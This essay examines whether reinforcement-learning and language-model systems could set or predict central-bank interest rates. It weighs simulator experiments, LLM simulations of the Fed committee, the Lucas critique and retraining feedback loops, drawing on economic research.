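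Flak left out people who change their expectations as soon as they learn of a new policy, partly for a technical reason. Reinforcement learning moves through a simulated economy one quarter at a time. But if firms set prices according to what they expect the central bank to do for years ahead, the simulator can't calculate this quarter's inflation without the bank's whole future policy, which the program is still learning. Flak calls this a major area for future research and hopes that methods that have beaten human experts at games can help. Chen, Cont and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning in a monetary model*, have applied such methods to the public's side of the economy.

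A better learning algorithm seems to matter less than the simulator. Wang, Feinstein and Chen (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Monetary Policy Under Macroeconomic Uncertainty*, compared nine learning methods in a linear economy that they fitted to American data from 1955 to 2025. Each quarter, a program could typically raise the policy rate by half a point, lower it by half a point or leave it alone. The reward was

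reward = −[(inflation − 2)² + 0.5 × (unemployment − 4.5)² + 0.1 × (change in rate)²]

The simplest method, tabular Q-learning, had the best average score. It sorts economic conditions into 1,512 categories and keeps a table with a value for each possible action in each category. After every simulated quarter, it moves the value of the action it took towards the sum of the reward it received and the highest value in the economy's new category. A deep Q-network replaces the table with a neural network.

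| Policy | Average total reward | Spread (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Tabular Q-learning | −615 | 310 |
| Deep Q-network | −681 | 438 |
| Taylor rule | −683 | 502 |
| Never change the rate | −715 | 409 |
| SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning | −786 | 447 |

Most of the gaps between methods are too small to support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that simple methods can outperform sophisticated ones. They averaged each score over 100 to 200 simulated histories of up to twenty years. If the histories for each method were independent, the lead of 66 over the deep network has a margin of error of about 75 to 105. The lead over the Taylor rule is uncertain too. Only the gap between the best and worst methods in the table is clearly larger than chance would explain, and those two methods are so alike that details of the set-up probably matter more than the type of algorithm. Wang and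 colleagues calculate that the difference between the top two is negligible in size. The results do suggest that deep learning has no great advantage when the simulated economy consists of a few linear equations.

A policy of never changing the interest rate scored within 5 percent of the Taylor rule, even though it violates the Taylor principle. Wang and colleagues suggest that their environment may reward stability. A more likely explanation is that inflation usually came back down in the data with the Fed's help, but in the fitted equations much of that decline happens without the Fed. A program trained in this environment therefore gains little by learning to fight inflation.

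Using data back to 1955 does not solve this. That period includes both the weak responses of the 1970s and the firm ones that followed, which is the kind of variety a learned policy needs. But Wang and colleagues fitted a single set of coefficients to all seventy years, so the public in their model behaves in the same average way throughout. They acknowledge that they trained and tested the programs in the same fixed model, and that real economies could change in ways the model does not include.

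In the euro area, a single interest rate has to suit countries with very different public finances. *European sovereign debt control through reinforcement learning* (Khundadze and Semmler, 2025) divides four of the area's largest economies, Germany, France, Italy and Spain, into a northern and a southern group and simulates monetary and fiscal policy together. Its program is trained to keep inflation, the output gap and public debt close to their targets. It uses soft actor-critic, which also pairs an actor with a critic but rewards the actor for varying its choices while it learns.

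Khundadze and Semmler compared the learned policy with nonlinear model predictive control, an established engineering method that uses a known model to plan several periods ahead and replans as conditions change. The learned policy did about as well and in some cases better. This is good evidence that the program solved the problem it was given, because the benchmark is strong. It is weaker evidence of what a central bank could achieve, because the experiment assumes that governments and the central bank cooperate fully. A public debt target would also reward a program for keeping interest rates low when inflation called for higher ones. As in most of the other experiments, the public can't respond to the policy itself.

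### Thousands of simulated years, few real ones

Hinterlang and Tänzer trained their program on up to 25,000 simulated quarters in a single run, or more than 6,000 years, all generated by equations they had fitted to 80 real quarters. More simulated data helps a program find the best policy for those equations, but it adds no information about the economy.

Eighty quarters of data is very little for training a neural network. The two networks that represent the economy have 52 adjustable parameters between them, compared with 12 in the linear version. To guard against fitting noise, Hinterlang and Tänzer held back the last 15 percent of the data, about 12 quarters, and used them to choose the networks' size and when to stop training. Those quarters cover only about three years of fairly calm economic conditions. Neighbouring quarters are also very similar, so the data contain much less independent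 evidence than the same number of unrelated observations would.

A central bank can't easily get more data. Older data come from an economy whose industries, wage bargaining and Fed were different, and using only recent data leaves out the rare events that matter most. Hinterlang and Tänzer's data include no banking crisis on the scale of 2008 and no period in which the policy rate reached zero, so their program learned about the zero lower bound entirely from simulation. They also used revised figures, whereas a program in actual use would receive the first estimates.

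Committee decisions are also scarce. The Fed left interest rates unchanged at about 65 percent of its meetings from 2004 to 2024, so a model trained to imitate its decisions has fewer than three changes a year to learn from.

### Copying the committee

Large language models offer a way round this scarcity, because their training text already includes a great deal about central banking. *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to simulate the Fed's committee at the 16 scheduled meetings of 2023 and 2024. One copy of the model, the analyst, reads the odds that financial markets give to each possible decision. Another, the economist, drafts three options. Three more copies, representing typical kinds of committee member, study economic data and the Beige Book, the Fed's collection of reports from businesses around the country, then discuss the options and vote.

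The best version matched the Fed's exact decision at 15 of 16 meetings (93.75 percent). In its one miss, it got the direction right but the size wrong by a quarter of a point. Two other versions matched 14 decisions, so the improvement that Hou and colleagues credit to more concise reasoning is a single meeting. With so few meetings, a score of 15 is compatible with a long-run success rate anywhere from about 70 percent to nearly 100.

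A program that always voted to leave the rate unchanged would have been right at 9 of the 16 meetings. An earlier statistical method, an ordinal random forest, got the direction right at 10. Hou and colleagues don't report how well following the market odds alone would have done, which would be the most telling comparison. Their program's inputs include those odds, along with the committee members' own published projections of the year-end policy rate. Two days before a meeting, market odds are usually a good guide to what the Fed will do. A central bank could not use such a program to decide its rate, because the program relies on odds set by traders who are trying to guess that decision.

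Some of the answers may also have been in the program's training data. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, so that data could include news reports of the decisions made in 2023. This problem, called leakage, is worse in a second test, which used the eight meetings of 2018, because those decisions had been public for years when GPT-4o was trained. Hou and colleagues found that the program matched all eight decisions, while an earlier simulated committee called MiniFed matched six.

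Hou and colleagues reply that their agents reason from the data of the time, and that this reasoning does better than the model's stored knowledge alone. That shows the data help, but it doesn't rule out that memory helps too. A cleaner test would use only meetings held after the model's training data end. At eight meetings a year, collecting another 16 would take two years.

A second simulated committee had a harder task and did much worse. In *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs*, Takano, Hirano and Nakagawa (2025) gave seven copies of the smaller model GPT-4o-mini different attitudes, from strongly hawkish (quick to raise rates against inflation) to strongly dovish (quick to cut them to support the economy). The copies read extracts from the Beige Book, three months of inflation and unemployment figures, and the last two rate decisions, but did not see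 market odds or Fed policymakers' projections. They debated for up to ten rounds about what the Fed would do two weeks later.

Takano and colleagues tested a simulated committee on 60 Fed meetings between 2000 and 2025. They left out meetings where the Fed made the same decision as at the meeting before or after, because such decisions are too easy to predict. The committee predicted 31 of the 60 decisions correctly. The Fed left the rate unchanged at 30 of the 60 meetings, so a program that always voted for no change would have got 30 right. But the committee never predicted a rise when the Fed cut or a cut when the Fed raised. Most of the meetings took place before OpenAI released the model, so its training data could have included the Fed's decisions, but this leakage did not guarantee a good score, at least with a small model.

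The two studies differ too much to compare directly, but together they suggest that the Fed's decisions are easy to predict when markets and the committee have already signalled them, and hard to predict when policy is about to change direction. Those turning points also matter most for the public's expectations. A program that agreed with the Fed in calm times but missed the start of a campaign against inflation could therefore score well overall and still do serious harm.

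Matching the Fed's decisions is a different goal from meeting its mandate. A program that copied every decision since 2021 would score 100 percent and produce the same five years of above-target inflation. A program that raised rates sooner in 2021 would be marked wrong, even if the earlier increase would have kept inflation lower. These tests also start each meeting from the conditions that the real Fed created. If a program set the rate itself, its earlier decisions would affect the conditions it faced later, and its small errors could add up.

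Flak's experiment measured agreement with the Fed by correlation instead. The rates that Flak's program recommended for past conditions had a correlation of 0.87 with the Fed's actual rates, compared with 0.77 for the Taylor rule. The program's training rewarded good outcomes rather than agreement, so the program and the Fed may have found similar answers to the same problem. But correlation measures whether two series move together, so a program whose rate was always two points above the Fed's could still score well.

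Imitation has one advantage over optimisation. If a program reproduced the Fed's reaction function exactly, people would have no reason to change their behaviour, and the Lucas critique would have little force. But such a program could not improve on the committee. To do better, it would have to respond differently to the economy, and the old data would then no longer be a reliable guide.

### A harder test

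The simulator experiments show that reinforcement learning can find a good policy for a given model of the economy, but they can't show that the policy would work if the model were wrong. Hinterlang and Tänzer's structural test shows how much the ranking of policies can change under a different model.

Researchers could test this more directly by fitting a model economy to the years before Paul Volcker became Fed chair in 1979, training a policy in it, and then running that policy in a model economy fitted to the years after 1982. They could also do the reverse. Wang and colleagues' data already cover both periods. The public in the second economy would have learned to expect a different Fed, so a policy that relied on the old expectations should do visibly worse. Hinterlang and Tänzer leave it to future research to test the nonlinear rules in structural models that can accommodate them.

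## How large is the Lucas problem in measured economies?

Around 1979, by most estimates, the Fed began to respond much more strongly to inflation, which provides a real test of the Lucas critique. Reduced-form models, which describe statistical regularities without distinguishing those that would survive a change of policy, should then have stopped fitting the data, but several studies found that they still fit well. If people hardly changed their behaviour after a shift that large, a learned policy may be less risky than the illustrations with invented numbers suggest.

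### Why a large change left little trace

In *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, Rudebusch (2002) simulated economies in which Lucas's argument holds by construction, because people look ahead and know the Fed's rule. Each simulation ran for 120 quarters under an early rule and 120 under a later one. Rudebusch then fitted a model that uses only past inflation, output and interest rates, and applied a standard test of whether its coefficients differed between the two halves. He did this for three pairs of rules that economists had estimated from the Fed's record and three assumptions about how much people look ahead, with 5,000 simulated histories for each combination.

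Such a test gives a false alarm about 5 percent of the time when nothing has changed. When the rule did change, the test signalled a change in only 6 percent of histories in the median case, and in 15.8 percent at most. Lucas's effect was present in all of these economies, but an economist with sixty years of data would usually have missed it.

The effect was hard to detect partly because it was small. The most useful measure is the sum of the coefficients on past inflation, which shows how strongly inflation carries over into later quarters. In the version where firms give equal weight to past and expected inflation, this sum ranged from 0.72 to 0.90 across the six rules, and it varied less in the other two versions. The effect was small partly because interest rates only weakly affect spending in Rudebusch's estimates. When the influence of interest rates on spending was roughly doubled,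 the test detected the change in up to 45 percent of histories.

The difference between 0.72 and 0.90 can matter. Suppose a shock adds one point to the annual rate of inflation in one quarter, and output stays at its sustainable level. Prices end up 0.9 percent higher if the sum is 0.72, and 2.5 percent higher if it is 0.90. Rudebusch judged the differences to be small after comparing the fitted models under a single rule that raises interest rates firmly when inflation rises. A program that responded weakly would offset less of the extra inflation.

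### Structural models were no more stable

Economists responded to Lucas by developing structural models, hoping that goals and constraints would stay fixed when policy changed. In *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?*, Estrella and Fuhrer (1999) checked this with American data from 1966 to 1997. They compared a backward-looking model, in which inflation and output depend on their own past, with two forward-looking models derived from the decisions of households and firms. They fitted each model to the data up to the third quarter of 1979, used it to predict every later quarter, and tested whether its coefficients had changed after that date.

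| Model | Probability of so large a shift by chance | Correlation with actual inflation after 1979 | Correlation with actual output gap after 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward-looking | 35% | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Forward-looking | close to 0 | −0.90 | 0.18 |
| Forward-looking, with persistent shocks | 0.15% | 0.64 | 0.11 |

The simple forward-looking model's failure is uninteresting because the model fitted so badly, even before 1979, that the test could find a change only in the average levels of inflation and output. The backward-looking model also looks better in the table than it should, because its predictions start each quarter from the latest actual figures, so errors don't build up as they would in a simulator that runs for years. When Estrella and Fuhrer estimated the date of the break from the data instead of fixing it in advance, the backward-looking model failed too, with a p-value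 of about 0.02. They concluded that none of their models could be said to have been stable over the whole period.

Newer structural models have a similar problem. Hurtado's *DSGE Models and the Lucas Critique* finds that most parameters of one such model drift over time. This weakens the best evidence for learned policies, which is that some of Hinterlang and Tänzer's rules worked well in structural models. That test assumes the models' parameters would stay the same under the new rule.

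### What the tests can miss

Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, asked why most economists believe in the critique when the data seem to give it so little support. In Lindé's simulated economy, the critique mattered a good deal, but a standard test could not detect it in samples of realistic size. Rudebusch objected that this economy reproduces actual business cycles poorly and that its central bank sets the money supply instead of an interest rate. The two disagree about how large the effect is, but in both sets of simulations the tests usually missed it. A reduced-form model that passes such a test may therefore still mislead the designers of a learned policy.

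Rudebusch's simulations also leave out one of the most important changes of the period, the Fed's apparent breach of the Taylor principle before 1979. An economy under such a rule has no stable path to simulate, so Rudebusch raised the Fed's early interest-rate response from about 0.8 points per point of inflation to 1.1. Surico and Lubik (2010) kept the weak response in *The Lucas critique and the stability of empirical models*. They found that the change of rule altered both the coefficients of a backward-looking model and the size of its errors. Once they allowed for the change in the errors, the critique mattered in practice. A learned policy that responded too weakly to inflation would create the conditions they studied.

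The other omission is a change in the inflation target. If the Fed tolerated ever higher inflation in the 1970s and then stopped, average inflation would have changed even if each shock faded as fast as before. Inflation did become less persistent. In the official consumer price index, the correlation between one year's inflation and the next year's was about 0.6 from 1966 to 1982 and about 0.2 from 1993 to 2019. Inflation averaged 11.0 percent in 1974 and was still 5.8 percent in 1976, despite a deep recession. It averaged 3.8 percent in 2008 and slightly below zero in 2009.

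The change is in the direction that Lucas's argument predicts, but policy doesn't explain all of it. A financial crisis and a collapse in oil prices explain much of the fall in 2009, and the upward drift of the 1970s raises the earlier correlation. Whatever the cause, the change is large enough to mislead a program trained only on data from the later decades.

### Deviations too small to notice

Estimates from past data remain fairly reliable when a central bank departs from its usual policy by too little for people to notice. Leeper and Zha (2003), in *Modest policy interventions*, set that limit by calling a departure modest if its effects look like those of the bank's ordinary random departures.

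To measure modesty, they list the surprises that the planned departure would require, each in units of the usual (standard deviation) size of a surprise. They then compute

modesty statistic = (c₁e₁ + c₂e₂ + … + cₖeₖ) / √(c₁² + c₂² + … + cₖ²)

Here e₁ is the first month's surprise and c₁ is its estimated effect on an outcome such as the price level at the end of the period. Later months are numbered the same way. The top of the fraction is the total effect of the plan, and the bottom is the typical effect of random surprises over the same months. A value near or beyond ±2 is a warning that people may notice.

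Suppose every surprise has the same lasting effect, and the bank loosens policy by two thirds of a standard deviation each month for four years. The statistic is then 48 × 2/3 divided by √48, or about 4.6. No single month looks unusual, but the statistic is large because the surprises all go in the same direction, whereas random surprises would partly cancel out.

Leeper and Zha checked this reasoning in a simulated economy with two policies, one producing money growth of about 3 percent a year and the other about 13 percent. People see money growth but not the policy behind it, and they update their beliefs every month. After four years of small surprises, they were almost sure that policy had changed, and their new beliefs cancelled nearly all of the gain in output. The persistence of the surprises affected beliefs more than their size did. When Leeper and Zha packed the same total into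 four months of enormous surprises, people changed their minds at once but changed them back when the surprises stopped, and after four years hardly any effect of the change in beliefs remained.

Using a model fitted to monthly American data, they then applied the statistic to the Fed's choices in September 1990, when the policy rate was 8.20 percent. Keeping the rate there for four years scored −7.1 for output and 6.7 for unemployment. The Fed would normally have cut the rate as the economy weakened, so holding it constant would have departed further and further from its usual behavior. Never changing the rate, which did nearly as well as the Taylor rule in one of the reinforcement-learning experiments, would fail this check badly.

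A tighter policy lasting four months, with the rate at 8.70 and then 8.95 percent, scored no more than 1.5 on any measure but still had substantial effects. Compared with the Fed's actual path, it raised the estimated probability of a recession in 1991 from 27 to 53 percent, and the probability that inflation would stay below 5.5 percent in both 1992 and 1993 from 36 to 57 percent. So a learned policy could improve on a committee's decisions, or do real damage, without departing far enough for the Lucas critique to apply.

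### Using policy surprises to predict a new rule

A central bank that wants to adopt a visibly different rule can't rely on its policy changes being modest. McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, found a way to predict the effects of a new rule from past policy surprises, without a full structural model. Their method depends on one assumption about behaviour, which is that households and firms care about the path of interest rates they expect, and not about why they expect it. People will then respond to a new rule in the same way as to a set of surprises under the old rule, if both lead them to expect the same path.

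In a hypothetical example, an oil shock raises inflation for two years. The central bank's current rule raises the policy rate by 1.2 percentage points for each point of inflation above target, and the bank is considering a rule that would raise it by 2. Researchers have measured how the economy responded to two kinds of surprise under the current rule: an immediate rate rise and news of a rise next year. The news lowers inflation this year as well, because people act before the rate rises.

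| | Rate, year 1 | Rate, year 2 | Excess inflation, year 1 | Excess inflation, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil shock under the old rule | +2.4 | +1.5 | 2.0 | 1.25 |
| Surprise rise of 1 point this year | +1.0 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| News of a half-point rise next year | 0 | +0.5 | −0.1 | −0.15 |
| Total | +3.4 | +2.0 | 1.7 | 1.0 |

In the bottom row, the rate is twice the excess inflation in both years, as the new rule requires. The researchers have therefore found what would happen under a rule that the bank has never used. They chose the sizes of the two surprises to make the rule hold, and needed no other information about how households and firms decide.

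Both surprises come at the start, so people expect the whole new path from the first year. In an older method, which Christopher Sims and Tao Zha proposed in 1995, the bank surprises people again in each period. The rate follows the new rule, but people keep expecting the old one, so the Lucas critique applies in full.

McKay and Wolf also assume that the economy is linear, so it responds the same way in good times and bad. Their method therefore doesn't cover the zero lower bound or learned policies that respond differently in booms and slumps. It is also unsuitable for a change in the inflation target, which would move the economy to a new long-run position rather than change how it recovers from shocks.

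The assumption about behaviour fails if people learn about the economy from the bank's decisions. A firm might read an unexpected interest rate rise as a sign that the bank has seen strong demand coming, and raise its prices. The same interest rates would then have different effects depending on why the bank set them. The assumption fails in Lucas's own model, in which sellers can't see the general price level. A learned policymaker could easily cause the same problem if traders believed it had better data than they did.

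The practical obstacle is the number of different surprises needed. The two-year example required two kinds, and matching any possible path over forty quarters would require forty. Researchers have only a few, so McKay and Wolf look for the combination that comes closest to satisfying the new rule. They use two well-known series of surprises, one in which the rate change is brief and another in which it builds up gradually. For a shock to investment, these are enough to match several alternatives closely, including a Taylor-type rule and a policy that minimises a loss function for inflation and output, but not a fixed interest rate.

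A rule that breaks the Taylor principle may allow more than one outcome. The method finds one of them, which may not be the one people come to expect.

### What two papers from 2026 add

Even with enough kinds of surprise, researchers can only estimate their effects. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* compares two ways of choosing policy from these estimates. The usual method treats the best estimate as true and picks the best policy for it. The alternative picks the policy with the lowest average loss over all the plausible estimates. In simulations, averaging gave the lower expected loss for at least 95 percent of the plausible values. When policy worked through repeated surprises, the usual method's typical excess loss over a policymaker who knew the true effects was almost eight times that of averaging. It was three times as large when the bank announced its path in advance.

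The paper then chooses a two-year path for the Fed's rate, starting at the beginning of 2006. With repeated surprises, both methods produced a much tighter policy than the Fed's. But the surprises had to be large for several quarters in a row, and it is hard to believe people would have been surprised every time. With an announced path, the averaging method produced a moderate rise followed by cuts, while the path from the usual method changed shape and even direction. Like the usual method, reinforcement learning in a single fitted economy treats one set of estimates as the truth, so the learned policies tested so far are probably fragile in the same way.

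A local projection is a regression that predicts an outcome some months ahead directly, without modelling the months between. In *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models*, Endong Wang (2026) proves that in a linear economy, local projections, reduced-form models and forward-looking structural models all predict the same effects of a different interest-rate path if they agree on the effects of a surprise. Agreement among the three would therefore give a central bank much less than three independent confirmations.

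Wang describes a related equivalence, between a new rule and a series of surprises, as "a scope condition rather than a resolution of the Lucas critique". Researchers can use it to establish where their estimates apply, but they can't tell from those estimates whether people would see a particular policy as a temporary departure or as a new regime. With Wang's method, a central bank can at least calculate the surprises that a proposed policy path would require and check before it acts whether they are large, persistent and all in one direction.

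### Which learned policies would be modest?

A program that closely imitates the committee would be modest, and so would a forecasting model that moves the rate a few tenths of a point, sometimes up and sometimes down. Leeper and Zha's figures for October 1990 imply that a surprise of the usual size moved the policy rate about a third of a point in its first month. If the effects lasted, about fourteen such surprises in the same direction over four years would bring the statistic to 2.

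Hinterlang and Tänzer's learned rules were much less modest. For each point of inflation, the simplest rule from their linear economy raises the interest rate by about a point more than the Taylor rule does. That difference is about the size of the historical shift that Rudebusch simulated, so on its own it might change the public's behaviour only a little. But the rule also sets a high rate of 6.2 percent in normal conditions. If the neutral real rate is 2 percent, inflation would settle at about 0.6 percent under this rule and about 3 percent under the corresponding rule from the neural economy. Adopting either rule would in effect change the inflation target, and neither Rudebusch's reassuring results nor McKay and Wolf's method covers such a change.

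The weak-response program is the hardest case to judge in advance. In calm years it would set almost the same rate as its predecessor, so it would pass a modesty check on those years. After an inflation shock, it would keep the rate too low month after month, just when people were watching most closely. A useful check would therefore have to test the program on simulated inflation shocks as well as recent data.

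Announcing that an AI system will set interest rates could change people's beliefs about policy even if the system's decisions were modest. In Leeper and Zha's model, people learn about policy only from what the central bank does, and they begin with a firm belief that the existing policy will continue. Leeper and Zha warn that their statistic can mislead if that belief is not firm. The announcement could weaken the belief before the system made any decisions. Even if the first few rates exactly matched those the committee would have set, people could still expect a different response to the next oil shock or banking crisis.

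A change of decision-maker doesn't always change the policy regime. Estrella and Fuhrer tested whether the Fed's reaction function changed when Greenspan took over in 1987 and found no significant evidence that it did. People could also judge Greenspan by the record of earlier chairs, who had worked in the same institution with much the same staff. A learned AI system would have no predecessors of its own kind, so people would have less reason to expect policy to continue as before.

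## Can a system be trained to allow for the public's reaction?

People would probably expect a different policy once a learned system set interest rates, so its designers might try to account for that reaction in training. They could simulate a public that adapts to the system's policy, retrain the system on data its own decisions produce, or choose a policy that performs acceptably under many assumptions about how the public will react. All three methods require some knowledge of how people would respond to a policy that no central bank has tried.

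### A simulated household that learns

In most experiments with learned policies, the public keeps its old habits. In a paper published by the Bank of England in September 2025, Chen and colleagues instead simulated a household that uses reinforcement learning to work out how to live under a central bank's fixed rule.

Each quarter, the household sees last quarter's inflation, consumption and hours worked, along with its money and bonds, and chooses how much to spend, save in bonds and work. Its reward rises with consumption and money holdings and falls with hours worked. It has no information about how the economy works, or even that the central bank has a rule, so it adds some randomness to its choices to learn which ones earn a higher reward.

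The central bank's rule has a 4 percent inflation target and satisfies the Taylor principle near it. It also keeps the interest rate above zero, so it has to respond weakly when inflation is very low. This creates a second equilibrium, or resting point, at inflation of about 0.6 percent. In some runs taxes rise by enough to cover the interest on any extra government debt, and in others they don't respond to debt. The two inflation rates and two tax rules give four possible equilibria.

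In older research on adaptive learning, households forecast by averaging past data and then choose what is best given that forecast. Such households can reach only two of the four equilibria, one with 4 percent inflation if taxes respond to debt and one with 0.6 percent if they don't. The household in the Bank of England paper reached all four. An economy may therefore be able to settle at more equilibria than the older models allowed, and a policy that looks safe with one kind of simulated learner may not be safe with another.

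That result depends on early stopping, in which Chen and colleagues froze each of the household's choices once it came within 0.01 percent of its equilibrium value. When they let the household keep learning in the case of 4 percent inflation and responsive taxes, it reached the equilibrium after about 750,000 quarters, drifted away and then moved around it in long cycles. Real households don't know where the equilibrium is, so they can't stop learning when they reach it. According to the abstract of the January 2023 version, the household could solve the model in every case. The 2025 version adds that learning is slow and may be unstable.

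In most runs the household also started within about 1 percent of the equilibrium. When it could explore a range that included both inflation rates, it settled at 4 percent under both tax rules, although the lower rate would have made it slightly better off. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that a firm interest-rate response can stabilise the economy even when it starts far from equilibrium. But the household needed between 5 and 10 million quarters to settle. They suggest that real households could learn much faster by watching one another. If a million households shared all their experience, they could learn in five quarters what would take one household 5 million, though the paper doesn't model how the sharing would work.

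### From a learning household to a learning central bank

A central bank couldn't learn monetary policy in this model as it stands. Because prices adjust at once, output depends only on technology, and interest rates can't affect it. That leaves no trade-off between inflation and output to learn. The designers would have to add firms that change their prices only occasionally and set them with the future in mind. They would probably want several kinds of household as well, since a rate rise hurts borrowers and helps savers. Chen and colleagues warn that models with several learners can be difficult to build.

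The designers would also have to decide whether the central bank's program and the public learn at the same time or in turn. In the worked economy, inflation equals expected inflation plus half the output gap, and the loss function has targets of 2 percent for both inflation and the output gap. If the central bank and the public learn at the same time, each taking the other's current behaviour as given, inflation ends up at 6 percent, as it does under discretion. To avoid this, the designers would have to hold each policy fixed until the public had fully adapted to it, and only then score it. People would come to expect whatever inflation rate the policy set, so the output gap would be zero and 2 percent inflation would score best.

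This procedure takes a lot of computation. Even with early stopping, the household in the Bank of England paper needed about 1.2 million simulated quarters to adapt to one policy, and the designers would have to repeat this for every policy they scored. They might also score a policy against a public that had not finished learning, because *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* warns that these methods can settle on poor behaviour without any visible sign. Chen and colleagues offer a partial check, which measures how far the household's choices are from satisfying the conditions for an optimum.

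A simulated public that learns perfectly may still react differently from the real one. Suppose the designers assume that people come to expect half of any inflation above 2 percent, perhaps because surveys showed this during a mild episode. Under that assumption, the best commitment in the worked economy is 3 percent inflation, with an output gap of 1 percent and a loss of 2. If people instead come to expect the full 3 percent, the output gap is zero and the loss is 5, which is worse than the loss of 4 the bank could have had at 2 percent inflation.

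### Retraining on fresh data

Designers who don't trust their simulator can retrain the program on economic data collected after it starts setting policy. Retraining is the main response to models that change their own data, according to Fybish and Susnjak's review of 84 works.

Inflation rose by 0.8 points a year without limit under the program that learned from years when people always expected 2 percent inflation, and the program's forecasts got worse and worse. Suppose the designers instead survey the public each year and put the current figure for expected inflation into the program's equation. Inflation is then 2.8 percent in the first year, 3.44 in the second and 3.95 in the third, and it approaches 6 percent. The output gap shrinks from 1.6 percent to 1.28 and 1.02, and eventually to zero.

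The retraining works perfectly by the usual standards of machine learning, since the program forecasts inflation exactly every year, but the loss rises from 0.8 to 20. Like the discretionary policymaker, the program takes expected inflation as given each year and makes the best choice, so inflation again ends at 6 percent. If the designers had no survey and had to work out expected inflation from the previous year's results, inflation would go through 2.8, 3.6, 4.2 and 4.7 percent and still end at 6.

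The loss function is part of the problem. With an output target of zero, the retrained program would have kept inflation at 2 percent from the start. But retraining can also fail when the objective is sound, as the weak-response program shows. Once people noticed that it responded weakly, 80 percent rather than 10 percent of any excess inflation carried over into the next year.

If the designers retrain the program on those new data, it will learn that inflation now fades slowly. It will also find, as before, that inflation fades no faster after an occasional stronger response, because people have come to expect weak responses and a single exception doesn't change their minds. So it will go on responding weakly, with a loss of 25 per shock, compared with 10.1 under a firm policy that people trusted. In a real economy, higher rates also lower inflation by reducing demand, so a retrained program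 would find some reason to raise them, but it would still miss the effect of people trusting a firm policy.

### When retraining settles, and where

In both examples, retraining led to a policy that is the best one for the data it produces. Researchers in performative prediction call such a policy stable. Perdomo and colleagues contrast this with an optimal model, which has the lowest loss when each model is judged on the data it would itself produce. In the worked economy, 6 percent inflation is stable and 2 percent is optimal.

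Perdomo and colleagues also prove when retraining will settle down at all. Their condition is

sensitivity × smoothness / curvature < 1

Sensitivity measures how far the data move when the model changes by a given amount. Curvature measures how sharply the loss rises as the model moves away from the best one for its data, and smoothness limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. If sensitivity times smoothness, divided by curvature, is below one, each round of retraining changes the model less than the last, and the model converges to a single stable point. Otherwise, retraining may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half and 1 whenever it predicts less, so retraining alternates between predictions of 1 and 0.

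The worked economy can illustrate both results if the public's reaction varies. If people come to expect a share s of above-target inflation, each retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable point by 0.8 × s.

| Share expected (s) | Retraining settles at | Loss there | Best inflation rate to commit to | Loss there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 0.8 | 2.8% | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 2.2 | 3.0% | 2.0 |
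| 0.8 | 4.2% | 6.2 | 2.7% | 3.4 |
| 1 | 6.0% | 20.0 | 2.0% | 4.0 |
| 1.5 | never settles | – | – | – |

With s = 1.5, people expect any rise in inflation to accelerate, and inflation climbs from 2.8 percent to 3.8, 4.9 and 6.3 percent and keeps rising.

When people react weakly, retraining ends up close to the best policy. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that the distance between stable and optimal models is at most a multiple of the sensitivity. This guarantee is weak when the public reacts strongly, and Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) stress in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable models can be far from optimal. As s rises from 0.5 to 1, retraining still settles smoothly, but its excess loss rises from 0.2 to 16. A central bank therefore couldn't tell from watching the program converge whether the resulting policy was close to the best one.

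### A government that learns from the wrong model

Economists had studied a retraining policymaker well before this. In *The Conquest of American Inflation*, Thomas Sargent used one to explain the rise and fall of American inflation before and after 1979. He gives two accounts of how the Fed learned that higher inflation doesn't permanently lower unemployment. In one, officials accepted the theory. In the other, they kept re-estimating a mistaken Phillips curve, and the estimates eventually led them to a better policy.

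The second story is mostly too good to be true. *Escaping Nash Inflation* (Cho, Williams and Sargent, 2002) shows how it happens. In the model, only surprise inflation lowers unemployment, and the public forecasts inflation as well as possible. The government doesn't know this. Each period it fits a Phillips curve to past data, giving older data less weight, and chooses the inflation rate that looks best under the new estimates.

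On average, this process pulls inflation towards the high rate that discretion produces. Once inflation reaches that rate, the government's model is right about everything that regularly happens and wrong only about what would happen under policies the government never tries. Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium. Sargent (2008) observed that such equilibria "allow wrong models that match historical data to survive and to influence policy".

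Occasionally, though, an unusual run of shocks makes inflation and unemployment look unrelated. The government then sees less to gain from inflation and lowers it. The public expects the cut, so unemployment doesn't rise, and the new data weaken the apparent trade-off further. Inflation falls quickly to about zero. After that, inflation moves only through random surprises, which do affect unemployment, so the trade-off slowly reappears in the estimates and inflation creeps back up.

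A central bank that retrained a learned policy would also have to choose how fast to discount old data. In simulations by Cho and colleagues where an observation loses half its weight in about 69 periods, inflation repeatedly escapes from the high-inflation equilibrium and returns to it. If the government weights all its data equally, inflation converges to that equilibrium, according to QuantEcon's *Adaptive Agents in an Overlapping Generations Monetary Economy*, a lecture from an online economics project that Sargent co-founded. The government also has to make an assumption about how the coefficients of its Phillips curve drift over time. *Impacts of Priors on Convergence and Escapes from Nash Inflation* finds that this assumption affects how fast inflation converges and escapes, and that some versions produce cycles in a model that would otherwise be stable. An engineer might choose these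 settings for technical reasons without realising that they affect a country's average inflation rate.

The model has some support in the historical record. In *Shocks and Government Beliefs*, Sargent, Williams and Zha fitted a version of it to American data. By their estimates, shocks in the 1970s led the Fed to misjudge the trade-off between inflation and unemployment, and by the early 1980s its beliefs had changed enough to account for Volcker's disinflation. Sargent and Williams have since applied the same tools to the inflation of the 2020s, and QuantEcon's *The Lost Conquest* follows that work.

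Learning does not always lead a policymaker to high inflation. The model in *Why Inflation Rose and Fell* also fits the American record well, but its self-confirming equilibrium has low inflation. Inflation in the model stays high for long periods when policymakers underestimate both the unemployment rate that the economy can sustain and the persistence of inflation. If that account is right, retraining would eventually lead a program back to low inflation, but the country might first go through a period like the 1970s.

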